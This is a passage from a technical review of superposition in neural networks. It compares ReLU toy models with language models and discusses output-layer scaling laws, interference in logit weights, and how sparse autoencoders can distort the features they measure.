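For the comparison, they trained ReLU-output toy models of several sizes and calculated the mutual information between the signs of two coordinates. This is 0 bits if knowing one sign doesn't help predict the other, and 1 bit if one sign determines the other and positive and negative signs are equally common.

| Network | Dimensions (d) | Features stored | Average size of overlap | Average mutual information between two signs (bits) |
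|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, n = 20 | 5 | 16 | 0.33 | 0.071 |
| Toy model, n = 40 | 5 | 16 | 0.33 | 0.052 |
| Toy model, n = 100 | 5 | 17 | 0.35 | 0.043 |
| Toy model, n = 100 | 20 | 41 | 0.05 | 0.0063 |
| Toy model, n = 200 | 20 | 46 | 0.07 | 0.0056 |
| Trained language models | 2,560–5,120 | Unknown | Unknown | 0.0005–0.0036 |

Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that real transformers do not seem to be under the pressure that forces features together in the smallest toy models. They describe the toy models with 20 dimensions as within the range of real transformers, but both values for those toy models are above 0.0036, the highest average they report for real models.

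The comparison provides little evidence about superposition, because the signs of coordinates don't measure the overlap between features. Suppose four equally common features in a plane point at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, and one is active at a time. The signs of the two coordinates are then (+, +), (−, +), (−, −) and (+, −) equally often, so they have zero mutual information, although four features share two dimensions. If only the features at 45 and 225 degrees exist, the signs always agree and their mutual information is 1 bit, even with only two features in two dimensions.

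The toy results suggest the same thing. Networks with 20 dimensions stored more than twice as many features as dimensions, yet the signs were almost independent. The mutual information fell roughly tenfold as d rose from 5 to 20, so it might well be lower in a toy model with thousands of dimensions than in the language models.

Another test by Nalagatla and colleagues is more relevant to linear reads. They trained linear classifiers and small networks with 128 ReLU neurons to detect 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and numbers, in the residual stream of Qwen 3.5-4B. The score in the table is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of the concept above a random token that isn't an example.

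| Training examples per concept | Linear classifier | Classifier with ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9964 | 0.9931 |
| 1,000 | 0.9991 | 0.9980 |
| 4,000 | 0.9992 | 0.9987 |

The ReLUs brought no benefit on average, so a linear read was enough to detect these concepts. But the test was easy for a linear read. The model processed each token alone, after only a start marker, so probably few features were active and interference was low. The 2,560 dimensions also had room for all 175 concepts to have orthogonal directions. The result supports the view that linear reads work well for common concepts, but the experiment didn't test them under high interference.

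### Overlaps at the output layer

The best quantitative support for the toy model comes from the output layer. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes that interference between features explains much of why wider language models have a lower loss.

The toy model in this study, like the original, has a ReLU on each output, tied weights and squared error. Its largest version has n = 10,240 features and a number of dimensions, d, between 8 and 1,024. On average, one feature is active per input, and some features are active more often than others. An active feature has a strength between 0 and 2. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored about d features and dropped the rest. It stored all n features when trained with a reversed form of weight decay that pushes every write vector towards length 1.

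When the network dropped features, its loss came almost entirely from the features it ignored, so it depended on how common those were. When the network stored everything, the loss was close to

L ∝ 1/d

for three quite different distributions of feature frequency. Doubling the width then halves the loss.

The researchers treated each token in a language model's vocabulary as a feature and its output vector U_v as the feature's direction. They measured four model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. No token had an output vector near zero, although there were far more tokens than dimensions. The average squared cosine similarity between output vectors fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, though the data were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line.

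They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/d^α + L₀

C and the exponent α are the same for all models, while L₀ is a separate floor for each combination of model family and text collection. This floor includes the inherent uncertainty of language, which increasing the width cannot remove.

| Networks | Exponent α |
|---|---|
| Toy model, feature frequencies fall exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
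| Toy model, feature frequencies follow a power law | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Toy model, feature frequencies fall linearly | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| Chinchilla models, calculated from published results | 0.88 ± 0.06 |

The alternative without superposition fits the measurements much worse. In the texts studied, a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If a model with 50,000 tokens stored only the d most common ones, then by the study's formula the ignored tokens would make up 36% of a text at d = 1,000 and 30% at d = 2,000. Loss would therefore fall much more slowly as d increased than the measured exponents imply.

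The agreement in exponents is not conclusive, because wider models in these families are usually deeper as well, and the fit cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. The study acknowledges this and suggests that the losses from limited width and limited depth may fall at similar rates. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/d, though for networks with more capacity than their task requires.

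### Where the ReLU comes in

The shrinking overlaps do not depend on a ReLU. When unit vectors far outnumber their d dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/d both in a tight frame and in a random arrangement. The measurement therefore confirms that the output vectors spread over the available dimensions, but it does not distinguish between arrangements produced by a ReLU, a softmax or chance.

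The effect on the toy model's loss is harder to separate from the ReLU. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* states that the ReLU and the bias don't affect the exponent, but its argument is informal. The dependence of the error on d is estimated for inputs with a single active feature, without solving for the best weights and biases.

Interference is nearly proportional to 1/d even without a ReLU when unit write vectors form a tight frame and are read linearly. But the best linear model shortens its vectors or drops features, so its loss follows a different rule. The 1/d rule therefore requires something that keeps all the vectors long, which the reversed weight decay did directly in the toy experiments.

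Language models have no such rule in training. The study does not establish why they store every token, but it suggests that the softmax may be responsible. If a rare token's output vector is zero, its score is always zero, whereas a vector with negative overlaps can give it a lower score when other tokens are correct.

The study also derives the 1/d rule for a softmax output without using a ReLU. Suppose the normalized stream vector has length 1 and points in the direction of the correct token's output vector U_v. If the overlaps are small, the part of the loss that depends on their size is about

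½ e^(−‖U_v‖) Σ_{w≠v} (U_w · U_v / ‖U_v‖)²

where the sum runs over all the other tokens w. The squared overlaps fall as 1/d, so this part of the loss does too, provided that the lengths of the output vectors stay the same. In the models measured, the average length indeed depended little on size.

This derivation has a gap because long enough output vectors could make the loss from interference arbitrarily small, much as in the example of ten tokens on a circle. The study assumes that the uncertainty of language prevents this, since a model with very long output vectors would assign too much probability to a single continuation. The formula also gives the normalized vector a length of 1, whereas RMSNorm without its learned scale gives it a length of √d. The learned scale could make up the difference, but the derivation doesn't show that it does.

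### Unwanted connections to the output

Interference also affects how features act on the output. In the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, an MLP feature with direction gᵢ changes the score of token v in proportion to

U_v · W_out gᵢ

A feature's logit weight for a token is the feature's direct effect on that token's score. Olah and colleagues point out that the path from feature to score is linear except for the final normalization, which rescales the vector. The path runs through MLP activations and the residual stream, where many features share few dimensions. Each feature therefore gets small logit weights for unrelated tokens, which they call interference weights.

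Signs of interference appeared when Bricken and colleagues trained the same transformer again from a different random initialization and matched its features with those of the first. The two features for Arabic script were active on nearly the same texts, with a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features strongly raised the scores of tokens in Arabic script, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens looked like unrelated noise.

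An even clearer case is a feature that is active on abbreviations for the journal PLOS ONE and predicts the full stop that follows. Its activations in the two models had a correlation of 0.98, but its logit weights were negatively correlated. Only the full stop had a large weight in both. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the other effects may make little difference because those tokens already have very low scores. This is consistent with the softmax, under which changing the score of an already implausible token has little effect on the loss.

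Olah and colleagues reproduced these patterns in a standard ReLU toy model with 20 dimensions and 100 features, each active 2% of the time. The matrix WᵀW gives the strength of the connection from every input feature to every output. Ideally, each feature would connect only to its own output. To identify the useful connections, the researchers removed each one in turn and recorded how much the loss rose.

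In the first toy model, the useful connections formed a group of large positive weights, and the rest formed a broad peak around zero. The logit weights of a Hebrew feature in the language model had a similar distribution. In a second toy model, trained from a different starting point, the useful connections were again positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those of the first. This matches the comparison of the two Arabic features.

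However, the match was better when the toy model's training stopped early. After full training, the interference weights became more regular. In other fully trained toy models, features active 25% of the time formed pentagons. Features active only 0.1% of the time formed no clean shape, but their overlaps never exceeded a certain limit. A negative bias probably explains this limit, since overlaps below the threshold don't add to the loss.

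The toy model's regular shapes and sharp limit are the properties most likely to come from its ReLU, and they are missing from the language model's logit weights. For the base64 feature, useful and unwanted weights overlap in size, so no threshold separates them. The unwanted weights are evidence that features share dimensions, but not evidence for a ReLU at the output. Any network that passes 100 features through 20 dimensions has unwanted connections, and WᵀW describes them before the ReLU acts.

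Olah and colleagues call the work very preliminary. Testing it properly in a large language model would take a lot of computation, because a model with ten million features in each of two layers has 100 trillion possible connections between them, too many to remove one at a time.

### How the measuring tools shape the result

Most of these measurements depend on SAEs, which filter every feature as the toy model does and can create geometry that is not in the language model. Bricken and colleagues chose this design partly because it resembles an MLP layer. They worried that a stronger method might find features that the model cannot access. The design is reasonable for studying MLPs, but an SAE cannot show whether the model also filters its features.

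SAEs can also produce clusters from features whose directions are perpendicular. Suppose the write vectors for French and music are perpendicular, and a text has both features at strength 1. An SAE is usually penalised for the sum of its feature strengths, which is 2 for this text. If it also learns a direction for French music, halfway between the other two, it can represent the text with that feature alone, at a strength of √2 (about 1.41). The penalty therefore favours the combined feature, if the SAE has room for it. The new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both French and music, so a map of the SAE's directions shows three features close together, although the model stores only two perpendicular ones.

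The same applies to a continuous circle. A model might store the day of the week as two coordinates in a plane, without any superposition. An SAE could divide the circle into seven or more segments and give each its own feature, which would look like at least seven features in two dimensions. The calendar order probably comes from the model, because SAE training doesn't reward placing the days in sequence. But the number of features, and therefore the apparent amount of superposition, may come from the SAE.

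Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested SAEs on toy models where the true amount of superposition was known. They trained 100 ReLU toy models that store up to 20 features in five dimensions, and trained an SAE on the activations of each. To measure superposition, they added up the squared lengths of the feature vectors and divided by the number of dimensions. When they used the toy models' own weights, this measure was almost perfectly correlated with the overlaps they observed. When they used the SAE weights, it gave values from 0.1 to 0.7, but the correct values were 1 to 4. They attribute this error to the SAE's sparsity penalty, which changes the sizes of its weights.

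This failure concerns the lengths of the vectors, which don't affect the cosine similarities between SAE directions. But Barin-Pacela and colleagues found on synthetic data that the directions can also be substantially wrong.

Bereska and colleagues had more success with a measure based on how strongly the SAE's features are active. It starts with pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to feature i, and calculates

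F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F equals the number of features when all have equal shares and is lower when a few dominate. In the toy models, its correlation with the reference values was 0.94. In the small language model Pythia-70M, F was highest in the MLP layers, lower in the residual stream and lowest in the attention outputs.

Even this measure depends on the SAE's settings. In a small network trained on an artificial task, F levelled off as the SAEs grew larger, provided the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept rising, because the SAEs split features into ever finer parts. Bereska and colleagues therefore advise comparing networks only under identical SAE settings, and they caution against treating F as an exact count.

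Clusters could also come from the texts. Texts about French music resemble both texts about France and texts about music, so any activation space that places similar texts close together will contain clusters for an SAE to find, whether or not the model uses them as units. Nalagatla and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found similarly clean features even in transformers with random weights.

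Using tokens as features, as the output-layer study does, avoids these problems because the tokens and their output vectors are known exactly. But tokens are unusual features because only one can be the correct next token, whereas many features are active together in the residual stream. Output vectors are also read vectors, and the write vectors of middle-layer features may be arranged very differently.
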